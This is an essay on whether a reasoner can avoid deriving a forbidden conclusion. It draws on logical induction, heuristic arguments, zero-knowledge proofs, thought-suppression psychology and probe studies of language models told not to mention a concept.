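Programs that create encryption keys often use the Miller–Rabin test to find the large prime numbers they need. To test an odd number n, the program halves n − 1 until it reaches an odd number d, and picks a random number a smaller than n. It then finds the remainders of a^d, a^(2d), a^(4d) and so on, up to a^((n−1)/2), on division by n. If n is prime, either the first remainder is 1 or one of the remainders is n − 1. A composite number can produce the same pattern, but for at most a quarter of the choices of a, so its chance of passing 20 rounds, each with an independently chosen a, is at most 4⁻²⁰, or about 9 × 10⁻¹³.

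This is the probability that a composite number passes, which is different from the probability that a number that has passed is composite. The second figure also depends on how common primes are among the numbers tested. A random number near N is prime with probability of about 1/ln N, so about one in 355 odd numbers near 2¹⁰²⁴ is prime. Before the test, the odds are 354 to 1 that such a number is composite. Twenty passes multiply those odds by at most 9 × 10⁻¹³, so the probability that the number is composite is then at most about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, roughly 350 times the first figure. If the program tested only composite numbers, every number that passed would be composite.

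MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, recalls the mathematician Doron Zeilberger's prediction that a paper around 2100 might announce that a famous conjecture "is true with probability larger than 0.99999". MacFie doubts that such a figure could be objective. The best possible credence in a single mathematical statement is 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, so he thinks it makes more sense to judge a general method over many statements. The Miller–Rabin primality test can be judged this way because people can apply it to as many numbers as they like. The experts' 99% figure for P versus NP is much harder to assess because there is only one such question.

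### Arguments that fall short of proof

Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many, but *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) uses them to show how a mathematician can still reach a confident estimate. A random number n up to N is prime with probability of about 1/ln N, and so is n + 2. A mathematician who knows nothing about how the two events are related would naturally guess by multiplying their probabilities. This gives about N/(ln N)² pairs up to N, which grows without limit as N increases.

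The estimate can be wrong by chance. It gives about one pair between 10,000 and 10,100, and there are four. It can also be wrong because the two events are connected in a way that somebody may later notice. For example, the same reasoning applied to neighbouring numbers, x and x + 1, also gives infinitely many pairs of primes, with probability 1. But one of any two neighbours is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. The calculated probability accounts only for chance, so a reasoner should not treat it as its full credence.

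Such arguments are still available for many conjectures. Christiano and colleagues took a random sample of the 105 pages in Wikipedia's category of unsolved problems in number theory, and estimated that they could find an argument they considered convincing for more than 75% of the problems. They warned readers not to take this figure too seriously, because they were judging their own arguments. Some such arguments have supported conjectures that were later proved. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) cites one for Fermat's last theorem that Paul Erdős and Stanisław Ulam published in 1971, more than twenty years before Andrew Wiles proved the theorem.

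### A market in unproved statements

Standard probability theory doesn't allow any of these credences. If one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. Every statement implies every logical truth, so every logical truth must be as probable as "1 + 1 = 2". If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, an ideal reasoner has to be certain of it without doing the calculation. This rules out *logical uncertainty*, a credence between 0 and 1 in a statement that one's knowledge already settles.

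*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) traces attempts to relax this requirement. By 1950 the statistician I. J. Good had recognised the problem and proposed a weaker form of consistency for limited reasoners. The philosopher Ian Hacking suggested another in 1967. One approach in this tradition applies the rule about implication only after the reasoner has proved the implication. In 1964 the logician Haim Gaifman had described the consistent credences that a reasoner would have after thinking forever, which a limited reasoner can approach over time. None of this work determined what credence to have in a statement before anyone has proved it.

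Garrabrant and colleagues, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, based their answer on an imaginary stock market:

1. *Proofs.* A slow process publishes proved statements day by day. On day n, for instance, it might have published everything that follows from the axioms of arithmetic by a proof of at most n characters.
2. *Prices.* Each day the reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 on every statement. A share pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 75 cents represents a credence of 0.75.
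3. *Traders.* A trader is a computer program that looks at the prices so far and places orders to buy and sell. It may think for longer each day, but its running time can grow no faster than some fixed power of n. Its orders must also change smoothly as prices change.
4. *Exploitation.* On each day, the published statements leave open various possibilities about which other statements are true, and the trader's shares have a value in each. A trader exploits the market if the lowest of these values never falls below some fixed limit while the highest grows without limit.
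5. *The criterion.* The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no such trader exploits its prices.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever. A trader could buy one share a day and, once the proof appeared, gain 50 cents on each new share. The trader would have risked only what it spent before the proof, so it exploits the market, and a reasoner with these prices is not a logical inductor.

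Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a program can meet the criterion whatever the source of proofs. Because traders' orders change smoothly with prices, there are always prices at which a given trader makes no trades. The program combines more and more traders into one and sets prices at which the combined trader makes no trades.

Garrabrant and colleagues also proved that a logical inductor can assign high credence to statements before their proofs are found. Suppose a fast program writes out an endless list of true statements, one per day, and each has a proof that may take extremely long to find. Then the price of the nth statement on day n approaches $1 as n grows. If the price kept falling below 99 cents, a trader could buy a share, wait for the proof, collect the dollar and buy again the next time the price was that low. The trader's profits would grow without limit, by at least a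 cent per share, while it never risked more than about a dollar. No trader can do this to a logical inductor, so the price must eventually stop falling below 99 cents, and the same argument works for any price below a dollar. They compare the reasoner to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who learns to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

The theorem is about the long run, so it guarantees nothing about a particular statement on a particular day, and it puts no useful limit on how long the reasoner takes to learn the pattern. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical", and it has no method for choosing what to think about, which a restrained reasoner needs. But the theorem does show that even a reasoner with very good habits can become nearly certain of a statement without ever deriving it.

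### Leaving out a trader or an argument

Banning trades on the forbidden topic would be a natural way to build restraint into this market. Garrabrant and colleagues mention that slower traders would give "dumber" inductors, but they proved nothing about banning a topic, so what follows extrapolates from their framework.

Suppose the process has published the four facts about Ann, Ben and Cal and the rules about ages, and no trader may buy or sell "Ann is older than Cal". The price of that statement could stay at 50 cents forever. But traders can still buy "Cal is younger than Ann", which is true in every possibility the published statements leave open, so its price will approach $1. Without the ban, a trader could profit by buying the cheaper statement and selling the more expensive one until the prices matched. The ban prevents those trades, but the reasoner still comes to believe that Ann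 is older than Cal, in different words.

The ban could instead cover every statement that would settle which of the two is older. The reasoner's credences in those statements would then no longer have to be consistent with each other or with the facts. Anyone allowed to bet against it at 50 cents could win 50 cents each time, so how much it lost would depend on how often it had to act on those credences. Each of the four facts would still trade at about a dollar, and anyone who read those prices could work out which of the two is older.

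Later work on heuristic arguments raises a similar question about leaving out an argument. Christiano and colleagues want to find a *heuristic estimator*, a program that takes a statement and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess. They list six properties a good estimator should have, such as respecting proofs and ignoring irrelevant arguments, but in 2022 they knew of no estimator with all six. They also expect that even a good estimator will sometimes do worse after considering a valid argument, so withholding one isn't always harmful.

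Leaving out an argument can do a lot of harm, though, when the reasoner still uses related ones. For example, the simple estimate for the number of twin primes needs several corrections. If x is an odd prime, x + 2 is odd too, which doubles the expected number of pairs. Divisibility by 3, 5 and larger primes makes pairs rarer, and correcting for it multiplies the estimate by about 0.66. The fully corrected estimate is about 1.32 times the simple one. A reasoner forbidden to notice the point about odd numbers, but free to make all the other corrections, would arrive at about 0.66 times the simple estimate, which is half of what it should be and less accurate than the simple estimate itself.

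### How sure the reasoner can be about Ann and Cal

If a reasoner's credences are coherent, its credence in the premises sets a minimum for its credence in the conclusion they imply. Suppose it is 95% sure that Ann is older than Ben and 95% sure that Ben is older than Cal. There is at most a 10% chance that at least one of these is false, so it must be at least 90% sure that Ann is older than Cal. To be less sure than that and stay coherent, it would have to become less sure of a premise.

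Giving up premises, as in the theory of belief change, lowers the credence but not necessarily to one half. Suppose the reasoner gives up both facts about Cal and the birth years, and knows only that Ann is older than Ben. If all six orders of the three people were equally likely beforehand, three remain. From oldest to youngest, they are:

- Ann, Ben, Cal
- Ann, Cal, Ben
- Cal, Ann, Ben

Ann is older than Cal in two of the three possible age orderings in which she is older than Ben, so the reasoner's credence that Ann is older than Cal should be 2/3. This is higher than 1/2 because being older than Ben is some evidence that Ann is fairly old.

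More evidence of the same kind can raise the credence close to 1. Suppose Ann is older than everyone in a group of k people that doesn't include Cal. Cal is equally likely to belong in any of the k + 2 places in the age order, and only one place would make Cal older than Ann, so the credence that Ann is older than Cal is (k + 1)/(k + 2). This credence is 9/10 for a group of eight and 99/100 for a group of 98.

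None of those 98 facts mentions Cal, and even together they don't imply that Ann is older. A method that cuts only supporting sets for the forbidden conclusion would therefore leave all 98 in place. To lower its credence to 1/2, the reasoner would have to give up all of them, along with anything else that suggests Ann is older than average.

This reasoner can't work out which of the two is older, however long it thinks, because it no longer knows enough to tell. A reasoner that holds all four original facts but hasn't combined them is instead logically uncertain, and could settle the question at once by thinking.

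### Knowing that something exists without having it

A reasoner can believe that a solution exists without knowing one. Christiano and colleagues give the example of SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles data into a string of 256 bits. Treating its outputs as random and independent, they estimate about a 63% chance that at least one 256-bit input produces all zeros, but this estimate doesn't help identify such an input.

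The gap can remain even when there is a proof. Yudkowsky's mathematician, who must never learn whether 333 is prime, could avoid adding its digits or looking for factors. But by Fermat's little theorem, if 333 were prime, dividing 2³³² by 333 would leave a remainder of 1. The remainder is 256, so a mathematician who does this calculation knows for certain that 333 is composite without having found the factors 3 or 37.

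RSA encryption depends on this gap, with much larger numbers. An RSA public key contains a number that everyone knows to be the product of two primes, and messages stay private only as long as outsiders can't find those primes. In Gasarch's poll, the computer scientist Donald Knuth gave a similar example about algorithms. Mathematicians have proved that every family of networks of a certain kind has an efficient test for membership, but they know the test for only a few of them.

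A *zero-knowledge proof* is designed to convince someone that a statement is true without giving them any other usable information. Suppose you have a red ball and a green ball that look identical to a colour-blind friend. Your friend hides them, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and shows them to you again. You say whether they were swapped, and the two of you repeat this 20 times. If the balls were the same colour, you could only guess, and your chance of being right every time would be 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, your friend has excellent reason to believe that the balls differ, but still can't tell which is red.

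Google used a much more elaborate proof of this kind in March 2026. Its researchers had found ways for a future quantum computer to use fewer resources in breaking the elliptic-curve encryption that protects most cryptocurrencies. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) explained that they wanted people to know how urgent the danger was, but didn't want to help attackers. They therefore published the resources needed to run two quantum circuits, one needing fewer than 1,200 error-corrected quantum bits, and proved that they had such circuits without revealing them. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) explains that the part of the attack that needs the most resources computes an ordinary function of bits. A normal computer can therefore test that part of a circuit on random inputs,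 which made the proof possible.

Belief based on such a proof is only as reliable as the software that checks it. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how the security company exploited bugs in Google's code to produce a proof that it had a better result, when it didn't. Google fixed the code, and the bugs didn't affect its scientific claims.

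The circuits stayed secret for only about two months. Schrottenloher (2026), in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, published a full design with about 1.5% more quantum bits than Google's and between 6.5% and 10% fewer of the most resource-intensive operations. Craig Gidney, who had found Google's improvement, argued in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026) that the secrecy had been unlikely to last, because announcing a secret solution attracts people to the problem and knowing that a solution exists can make finding one much easier. His example was George Dantzig, who solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework.

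It is unclear how much the announcement helped Schrottenloher. Google had published a key technique four months earlier in a paper on a different quantum algorithm, and Gidney says Schrottenloher read Google's earlier papers and combined the ideas. The circuits were partly undiscovered public knowledge, like the link between fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome. The announcement added a definite question and the assurance that it had an answer.

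*ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes an open competition that soon went further, with more than 100 people and their AI agents working on the same part of the attack. By 26 July, the best circuit's score, the number of quantum bits multiplied by the number of resource-intensive operations, was less than half of Google's. Long and colleagues caution that the comparison is inexact, because the circuits do slightly different jobs and the researchers counted resources differently. They also credit the public record of shared improvements, so the result is not evidence of what people could do knowing only that a solution existed.

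### What refusing a derivation protects

Refusing a derivation can work when the aim is to prevent the use of a method. A reasoner may be certain that a large number has factors, or that a more efficient quantum attack exists, and still be unable to use them. Refusing protects less well against other people, who can search for the same method, and against a reasoner that later changes its mind, because both already know that the search is worthwhile.

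Refusal can also work when a decision requires a proof. A journal won't accept a theorem just because its author is 99% sure of it. But most decisions don't require proof. Doctors tested fish oil on people with Raynaud's because it seemed likely to help, and they would have learned nothing if they had waited for certainty.

Refusing to derive a conclusion may do very little to keep a reasoner from believing it. Someone who would rather not know a diagnosis gains little by skipping the test if the symptoms already make it 99% likely.

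Refusing to derive a conclusion also does little to stop the reasoner from acting on it. Suppose it has to give an heirloom to the older of Ann and Cal, and knows only that Ann is older than Ben. It will choose Ann, as it would with a proof, because a credence of 2/3 that she is older is enough to make her the better choice. To keep her age from affecting the decision, somebody would have to restrict what the reasoner may act on as well as what it may derive, for example by making it toss a coin.

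## Suppressing a thought

A reasoner that suspects or has worked out that Ann is older than Cal could still try to stop thinking about it. Psychologists have been studying how well people can do this since the 1980s, when Daniel Wegner asked students not to think about a white bear.

### The white bear experiment

Wegner, Schneider and colleagues described the experiment in *Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression* (1987). Thirty-four students sat alone and spoke their thoughts into a tape recorder. After a practice period, half spent five minutes trying not to think of a white bear and then five minutes trying to think of one. The other half did the tasks in the opposite order. All the students had to ring a bell whenever the bear came to mind, and the researchers counted the rings and the spoken mentions.

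| Group | Bear thoughts while trying to avoid them | Bear thoughts while trying to have them |
|---|---|---|
| Avoided the bear first | 6.3 | 22.1 |
| Avoided the bear second | 7.3 | 16.4 |

Students trying not to think of a white bear still thought of it more than once a minute. Those who first tried not to think of it later did so about a third more often than those who had started by thinking of it. Psychologists call this increase the *rebound*.

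The comparison has a weakness, because one group tried to think of the bear in its second period and the other in its first. Tiredness should have lowered the count in the second period, which makes the rebound more impressive, but extra practice at talking aloud could have raised the count.

Many students who were trying not to think of a white bear told themselves to think of something else. This worked while they kept talking, but the bear usually came back when they finished a sentence and fell silent. Wegner and colleagues suggested that a student might turn to the light switch, find it dull, try to remember what the task was, and so think of the bear again. They also suggested that each distraction would become linked with the bear, so that seeing the light switch or a chair would later bring it to mind.

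If distractions become reminders of the suppressed thought, a single distraction should create fewer reminders than many. In a second experiment, with 49 usable recordings, the researchers told one group to think of a red Volkswagen whenever they thought of the bear. These students later had 21.0 bear thoughts on average, compared with 34.1 for students who had suppressed the bear without the car and 15.5 for students who had started by thinking of the bear. Thinking of the car didn't reliably reduce bear thoughts during the suppression itself.

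### A search and a watch

Wegner developed a more general theory in *Ironic processes of mental control* (1994). On this theory, somebody who tries to control their thoughts starts two processes:

- An *operating process* searches for thoughts that fit the goal. For someone avoiding the bear, that means anything else. It takes effort and usually has the larger effect.
- A *monitoring process* searches for thoughts that don't fit the goal, in order to check whether the first process is still needed. It takes much less effort.

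The second process has to look for the bear, and looking for something makes it easier to notice. Normally this does no harm, because the first process fills the mind with other things. But the first process takes effort, so when stress, hurry or another task takes up a person's capacity, it falters while the second continues. Wegner's *How to Think, Say, or Do Precisely the Worst Thing* (2009) gives the example of a word-association task in which people had to respond quickly. They blurted out a word more often when trying not to think of it than when trying to concentrate on it.

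He also describes an experiment on keeping secrets. Each speaker had to describe a triangle to a listener and could also see a larger one that was hidden from the listener. Some speakers said "small triangle", which revealed that there was a larger one. Speakers did this more often when the experimenters had asked them to conceal the hidden shape.

A reasoner that wants to avoid a forbidden conclusion needs something like Wegner's second process, a *monitor* that checks whether thinking is approaching that conclusion. If the monitor works by keeping "Ann is older than Cal" ready for comparison, the reasoner's mind already contains the thought it is supposed to avoid. Wegner and colleagues had noticed a version of this problem in 1987, which is that to suppress a thought completely, a person would also have to suppress the plan to suppress it.

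Mental load makes suppression harder, and a capable reasoner is most likely to reach the forbidden conclusion while working on a hard related question, when it has the least capacity to spare. However, the theory is about human minds, where both processes share one pool of attention. A designer could run the monitor on separate hardware, where it would neither compete with the main reasoning nor make any thought easier for the reasoner to reach.

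### How well the findings have held up

Abramowitz, Tolin and Street (2001), in a review also called *Paradoxical effects of thought suppression*, combined the controlled studies and found a small to moderate rebound. Its size depended on what people were trying not to think about and how researchers measured those thoughts.

Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2020), in *Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression*, pooled 31 studies and looked separately at those that imposed a mental load, such as memorising a string of numbers. Every study compared people suppressing a thought with people trying to concentrate on it. The table gives the average differences in standard deviations, and a positive figure means that the people suppressing the thought had it more than those concentrating on it.

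| When the researchers measured the thought | Without load | Under load |
|---|---|---|
| During suppression | −1.38 | +0.34 |
| Afterwards | +0.19 | +0.08 |

Without cognitive load, people who try to avoid a thought have it far less than people who try to have it, so suppression usually works to some extent while it lasts. Under load, the difference reverses, as Wegner's theory predicts.

The reversal doesn't show that people under load would have been better off not trying. People trying to concentrate on the thought also fail under load, so the thought becomes rarer in the comparison group as well as more common in the group avoiding it. Wang and colleagues left out studies whose comparison group could think about anything, although that group is more useful for judging whether a ban backfires. Few studies imposed a load, and most of those that found the reversal used indirect measures,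 such as how much a word slows people in naming the colour of its letters. The one study under load that used self-reports didn't find the reversal.

The evidence for the rebound is weaker. Wang and colleagues conclude that it occurs with or without load, but their estimate for studies with load comes from only three studies, and its 95% confidence interval, −0.75 to 0.90, is compatible with a large effect in either direction. Even the overall rebound of 0.19 was no longer distinguishable from zero after a correction for the tendency of small studies to report large effects. That correction is unreliable when studies differ as much as these do, so they call for large new experiments with the methods fixed in advance.

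Niczyporuk (2025) is more sceptical about the rebound. Her review, *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts*, reports that the effect was in the opposite direction in 18% of the cases in the 2001 analysis and 46% of those in the 2020 one. She suspects that journals have favoured studies that found a rebound. She also points out that people have to decide for themselves what counts as thinking of a white bear, so one person might count a fleeting memory of the instruction and another might not.

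Wegner wrote in 2009 that the effects are often small, and that successful control is probably much more common than failure. The evidence therefore better supports the claim that suppression is imperfect, and the popular lesson that trying not to think of something makes people think of it more is too strong. Imperfect suppression is good enough for most purposes, since thinking of a white bear six times in five minutes harms nobody, but it is not enough when the reasoner must never reach a particular conclusion.

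### Traces that people don't report

People may also fail to suppress a thought without realising it. Kwok, Leys and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Thought-Control Failure*, looked for signs of this in vision. Participants read a phrase such as "red apple" or "green lime" and spent seven seconds trying either to imagine the object or not to. They pressed a key if the object came to mind against their will. Then they saw a red image with one eye and a green one with the other, and said which colour dominated.

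People who had tried not to imagine a red object then saw red more often than chance, and the same was true of green. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Controlling Our Thoughts Is Harder Than It Seems*, this happened even when they had not reported the thought intruding. Only ten people took part in the main experiment, though each completed more than 100 trials, and the five experiments together had 67 participants.

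Reading the words "red apple", without imagining an apple, probably isn't enough to make somebody favour red. In another experiment, participants avoided the object by thinking of something else, such as a white cloud, and the bias disappeared, although they had probably read the same phrases. Thinking of the white cloud also worked better than thinking of the red Volkswagen, which had not reliably kept thoughts of the bear away.

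A reasoner's sincere report that it isn't thinking about Ann and Cal is therefore weak evidence that the thought doesn't influence it. A side effect like the colour bias would matter, because that bias changed people's answers to a question about something else.

### Stopping a memory at its cue

Michael Anderson and Collin Green introduced a different method in 2001, with much more encouraging results. In their think/no-think task, participants first learn several dozen pairs of words. They then see the first word of a pair and have to either recall its partner or keep it out of mind. The experimenters leave some pairs out of this stage to serve as a baseline. At the end, participants take a surprise test in which they try to recall the partner of every word.

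People usually remember suppressed words less well than baseline words. They recalled 89.7% of suppressed words and 95% of baseline words in *Tracking the intrusion of unwanted memories into awareness with event-related potentials*, and 82.5% and 87% in *Preventing a Thought from Coming to Mind Elicits Increased Right Frontal Beta*. The more times people suppress a word, the more likely they are to forget it. In Anderson and Green's original work, the forgetting persisted even when participants were paid for each word they remembered, so they were probably not just holding back answers.

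This effect has a better record than the white bear's rebound, built over more than twenty years of using the Think/No-Think task. *Everything you ever wanted to know about the Think/No-Think task* (Nardo and Anderson, 2024) draws on that experience. Niczyporuk describes two meta-analyses that found small to moderate forgetting, but also lists failed attempts to reproduce it. The effect is less robust when the final test replaces the original word with a new cue, such as a category and a first letter. A new cue is a harder test because it shows whether the memory itself has weakened or only its link to the original word.

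Mamat and Anderson (2023) make the largest practical claim for this approach in *Improving mental health by training the suppression of unwanted thoughts*. During the COVID-19 pandemic, they trained 120 adults in 16 countries over three days. Each participant listed events that might happen to them and chose a reminder word for each event. About half then practised suppressing thoughts of events they feared, and the rest practised on neutral events. When a reminder appeared, they had to recognise which event it stood for and then stop themselves from imagining it. They did this 36 times for each event.

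Afterwards, participants recalled fewer key details of the suppressed events than of events they had not suppressed. Only one of the 120 recalled more about the suppressed events than before the training. Six of the 61 people who suppressed fears found those fears more vivid afterwards, but five of the six found their other fears more vivid too, so this was probably ordinary variation. Three months later the extra forgetting had disappeared, but the fears had not come back more strongly than before. People who had suppressed fears also reported less depression, and still did at three months.

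These results make it hard to argue that suppression generally backfires. It is less clear why the two methods produce different results. In the white bear experiment, people have one thought to avoid and nothing else to do, while in the think/no-think task they have many memories to stop and a definite moment to stop each one. Wegner suggested that watching for many things at once might make people watch for each less effectively. If he was right, a reasoner trying to avoid a single conclusion is more like the students in the white bear experiment.

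The reasoner could keep the two comparisons with Ben apart by refusing to recall "Ben is older than Cal" whenever Ben comes up. But when recall drops only from 95% to 89.7%, someone who tries to remember the suppressed fact still succeeds about nine times out of ten. Cal's school record or his birthday would also be a new cue, and suppression causes the least forgetting when the cue is new.

Suppression can also weaken memories that a person did not try to suppress. Niczyporuk describes an effect called the *amnesic shadow*, in which people remember an unrelated item less well if they see it shortly before or after suppressing a memory. This is probably because the brain stops a memory partly by reducing activity in the hippocampus, which it also needs to form and recall other memories. A person who avoided a conclusion this way would have slightly worse memory for other things that came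 up at the time. Software need not have this flaw, but the effect in people shows that a crude method of avoiding one thought can affect others.

### Language models told not to mention something

People can only report their thoughts, but researchers can inspect the internal activity of an open language model. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, did this with Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from the model's activity whether a concept was present. For each of 17 concepts, they then gave the model prompts such as "Describe an arctic environment", with or without an added instruction.

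The table shows the average probe scores for one way of reading the activity, at the layer where a direct ban raised the score most. The example is the white bear.

| Added instruction | Probe score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.160 |
| Include a white bear | 0.761 |
| Do not mention a white bear | 0.792 |
| Do not mention or allude to a large white arctic mammal | 0.664 |

At this layer, the concept was about as detectable when the prompt banned it as when the prompt asked for it. Across all layers combined, it was most detectable when requested, somewhat less when banned, and much less when the prompt didn't bring it up. Ramnauth and Scassellati therefore call their result persistence rather than a full white bear effect, which would require a banned concept to be more active than a requested one. Two other small models, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B-IT, showed the same order when the ban used a description.

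The bans also affected what the model wrote. It never named the banned concept, compared with 10% of the time when the prompt had no added instruction. But the researchers excluded responses that named the concept from their analyses of suppression, so it's unclear how much of the 0% rate is due to that exclusion. The responses were also slightly closer in meaning to the banned concept than responses to prompts with no ban, by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average. For instance, models told not to mention self-harm often wrote about crisis management and safety planning.

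Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) claim in *Don't Think of the White Bear* that they found a true rebound in nine open models. They gave each model a topic, told it not to mention a certain word, and added up to 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) of filler. They then measured how likely the model was to produce the banned word next. The word was more likely soon after the ban than after the longest filler, and the effect was strongest when the filler was about the same topic. When they switched off parts of the models one at a time, they found that some parts lowered the word's probability and others raised it.

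This result is weaker than it sounds. It compares how likely a banned word is soon after the ban with how likely it is after a very long filler, and language models tend to repeat words they have just read. "Eiffel Tower" might therefore be more likely soon after "do not mention the Eiffel Tower" simply because the prompt has just used those words. Mann and colleagues also describe a comparison with prompts that have no ban, but those prompts leave out the word too, so they can't separate the effect of the ban from the effect of mentioning the word. GPT-OSS-20B, one of the more recent models in the set, showed little rebound or even the reverse.

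Naming the concept also confounds the probe experiment. A model has to process the words "white bear" in "Do not mention a white bear" before it can follow the instruction, and the scores in the table come from the first layer, where the activity probably still reflects mostly which words are in the prompt. Banning the bear by description was a sensible check, but "a large white arctic mammal" identifies it nearly as well as its name does. A better comparison would be a prompt that mentions a white bear in passing without giving any instruction about it.

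Jack Lindsey of Anthropic came closer to testing thinking rather than mentioning in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He asked several Claude models to write an unrelated sentence while either thinking or not thinking about a given word, then measured how closely their internal activity matched the pattern for that word. The match was stronger after "think about" than after "don't think about", so the models had some control over it. But even after "don't think about", the match was stronger than for words the prompt had not mentioned.

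In 2026, other researchers repeated the test and reported, in a post on measuring activation control, that most models stayed near baseline when told not to think of a concept. That looks more like compliance than a white bear effect. The instruction names the word in both versions of the test, so the difference between the "think" and "don't think" results is more informative than either result alone.

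### A thought that nobody has named

All of these experiments supply the unwanted thought at the start. The students knew about white bears, the people in the think/no-think task had memorised the words, and the models had the concept in their prompts. A reasoner that practises restraint, by contrast, is supposed never to have drawn the forbidden conclusion. The experiments are therefore better evidence about how a monitor affects a mind than about whether a mind can refrain from making an inference.

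Like a secrecy policy for a database, a ban can forbid a question, such as whether Ann or Cal is older, without stating the answer. A monitor could then check for that question without containing the answer.

Watching for a question is still riskier than watching for a bear. A student who thought of a bear could go back to avoiding it. But if the reasoner thinks of the question "Which of them is older?" while it has both comparisons with Ben in mind, it is one easy step from the answer. If its suppression failed about once a minute, as the students' did, it would have many chances to take that step, and it only has to take it once. Distraction is also harder for the reasoner. A red Volkswagen has nothing to do with bears, but a reasoner working out when Ben was born has to think about the facts that lead to the conclusion.

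An experiment on whether people can refrain from drawing a conclusion would have to leave that conclusion unstated. Researchers could give three groups facts about a family, with a story that requires them to work out when Ben was born. The first group would get all four facts. The second would get the same facts and an instruction not to compare Ann with Cal. The third would lack one fact from each pair that implies the conclusion. The researchers could then time how quickly people respond to a word that fits the conclusion, as Lea did with readers of short stories. If the second group were as slow as the third, the instruction would probably have stopped the inference. If it were as fast as the first, people would have drawn the conclusion anyway and kept quiet about it.

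## Recognising a forbidden line of thought before completing it

A reasoner that has agreed not to compare Ann's age with Cal's has to notice when it is about to compare them. This leads to an argument that restraint defeats itself:

1. To avoid a conclusion on purpose, a reasoner must recognise when its thinking is heading there.
2. To recognise this, it must represent the conclusion.
3. To represent the conclusion is already to have it.
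4. So a reasoner can only avoid on purpose the conclusions that it already has.

Jean-Paul Sartre made a similar argument against Sigmund Freud, who held that a mental censor keeps unacceptable wishes out of consciousness. Du Plessis, in *A Philosophical Analysis of Sartre’s Critique of Freud’s Depth-psychological Account of Self-Deception*, quotes Sartre's objection that the censor must pick out a wish to hold it back, and must be aware of doing so, because "all knowing is consciousness of knowing". Boag, in *Psychoanalysis, self-deception, and the problem of teleology*, calls the general difficulty the problem of "knowing in order not to know".

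Du Plessis sides with Freud, because psychologists have a lot of evidence that people can have thoughts and motives they are unaware of. That is a fair reply to Sartre's claim about awareness, but it doesn't show that a mind can avoid deriving a forbidden conclusion. If an unconscious part of the mind works out that Ann is older than Cal and keeps this from the rest, the mind has still derived it.

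### Recognising, representing and believing

A reasoner that is deliberately avoiding a conclusion needs to recognise the lines of thought that lead to it only if it thinks about related questions. Someone who doesn't want to know the result of a football match can avoid all news for the evening and never have to recognise a report of the score, but they also miss the rest of the news. A reasoner could likewise avoid every question about this family's ages, but then it couldn't say when Ben was born.

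A reasoner can sometimes recognise a forbidden line of thought without representing its conclusion. If a friend says "You'll never guess who won", a football fan who doesn't want to know the result can cover their ears in time. The fan has represented the question of who won, but not the answer.

It may even be possible to react to something without forming any belief about it. Ruben Gur and Harold Sackeim played people recordings of voices. Some people denied that a voice was their own while their skin responded as it usually does when people recognise themselves. Gur and Sackeim inferred that these people held two contradictory beliefs. Mele (1997), in *Real self-deception*, replies that a bodily reaction may not require a belief, even an unconscious one. Another team found similar reactions to the voices of acquaintances, so the skin response may not have indicated self-recognition.

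The weakest step in the argument is the claim that representing a conclusion amounts to having it. A detective who writes "Did the butler do it?" doesn't yet believe he did, and a reasoner can likewise represent the question "Is Ann older than Cal?" without believing that she is.

Recognising a forbidden line of thought before completing it is harder than it looks if the Spinozan theory of belief is right. The theory holds that people automatically believe any statement they understand, and that rejecting it takes a further step. Bernhard, Frankland and colleagues (2023) scanned the brains of 70 people and reported evidence for this extra step in *Evidence for Spinozan “Unbelieving” in the Right Inferior Prefrontal Cortex*. The paper *Belief* cites experiments in which repetition raised people's truth ratings even for "The Earth is a perfect square". Under mental load, people also misremember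 false statements as true far more often than they misremember true statements as false.

Rating a statement as slightly more true is much weaker than believing it, and a machine need not share this habit. The theory is also about statements, and a question such as "Which of them is older?" contains no answer for the reasoner to accept.

The argument uses "represent" in two senses, so it is not a proof. A reasoner may have to represent a question to recognise a forbidden line of thought, but it has the conclusion only if it accepts an answer.

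### Hiding something from oneself

Self-deception raises a similar puzzle. On the traditional view, self-deceivers know the truth and intentionally get themselves to believe the opposite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) describes two paradoxes that result. In the static paradox, the person must believe something and its opposite at the same time. In the dynamic paradox, the person must fall for their own trick, although a trick usually fails if the victim knows about it.

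Donald Davidson's solution was to divide the mind. His version needs only a boundary between the conflicting attitudes, whereas some other philosophers treat the deceiving part as almost a second person. John Heil objected that a divided mind is implausible and that other models can explain irrationality without it. Amen's *Davidson on Irrationality and Division* defends Davidson on both points.

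Even if Davidson is right about people, he offers a poor model of restraint, because his self-deceivers start by recognising the truth. An official hides his part in a crime from himself because he recognises that he took part. Similarly, one side of a divided reasoner would have to conclude that Ann is older than Cal before it had anything to hide.

Mele denies that ordinary self-deception involves an intention to deceive oneself. On his account, what people want to be true affects which evidence they notice, how they interpret it and where they look for more. He cites an experiment by Ziva Kunda, who gave 75 women and 86 men an article claiming that caffeine endangered women's health. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Among the men, whom it didn't threaten, heavy consumers were slightly more convinced than light ones.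 The women who consumed a lot could have read the article more critically or less carefully, without first believing it and then talking themselves out of it.

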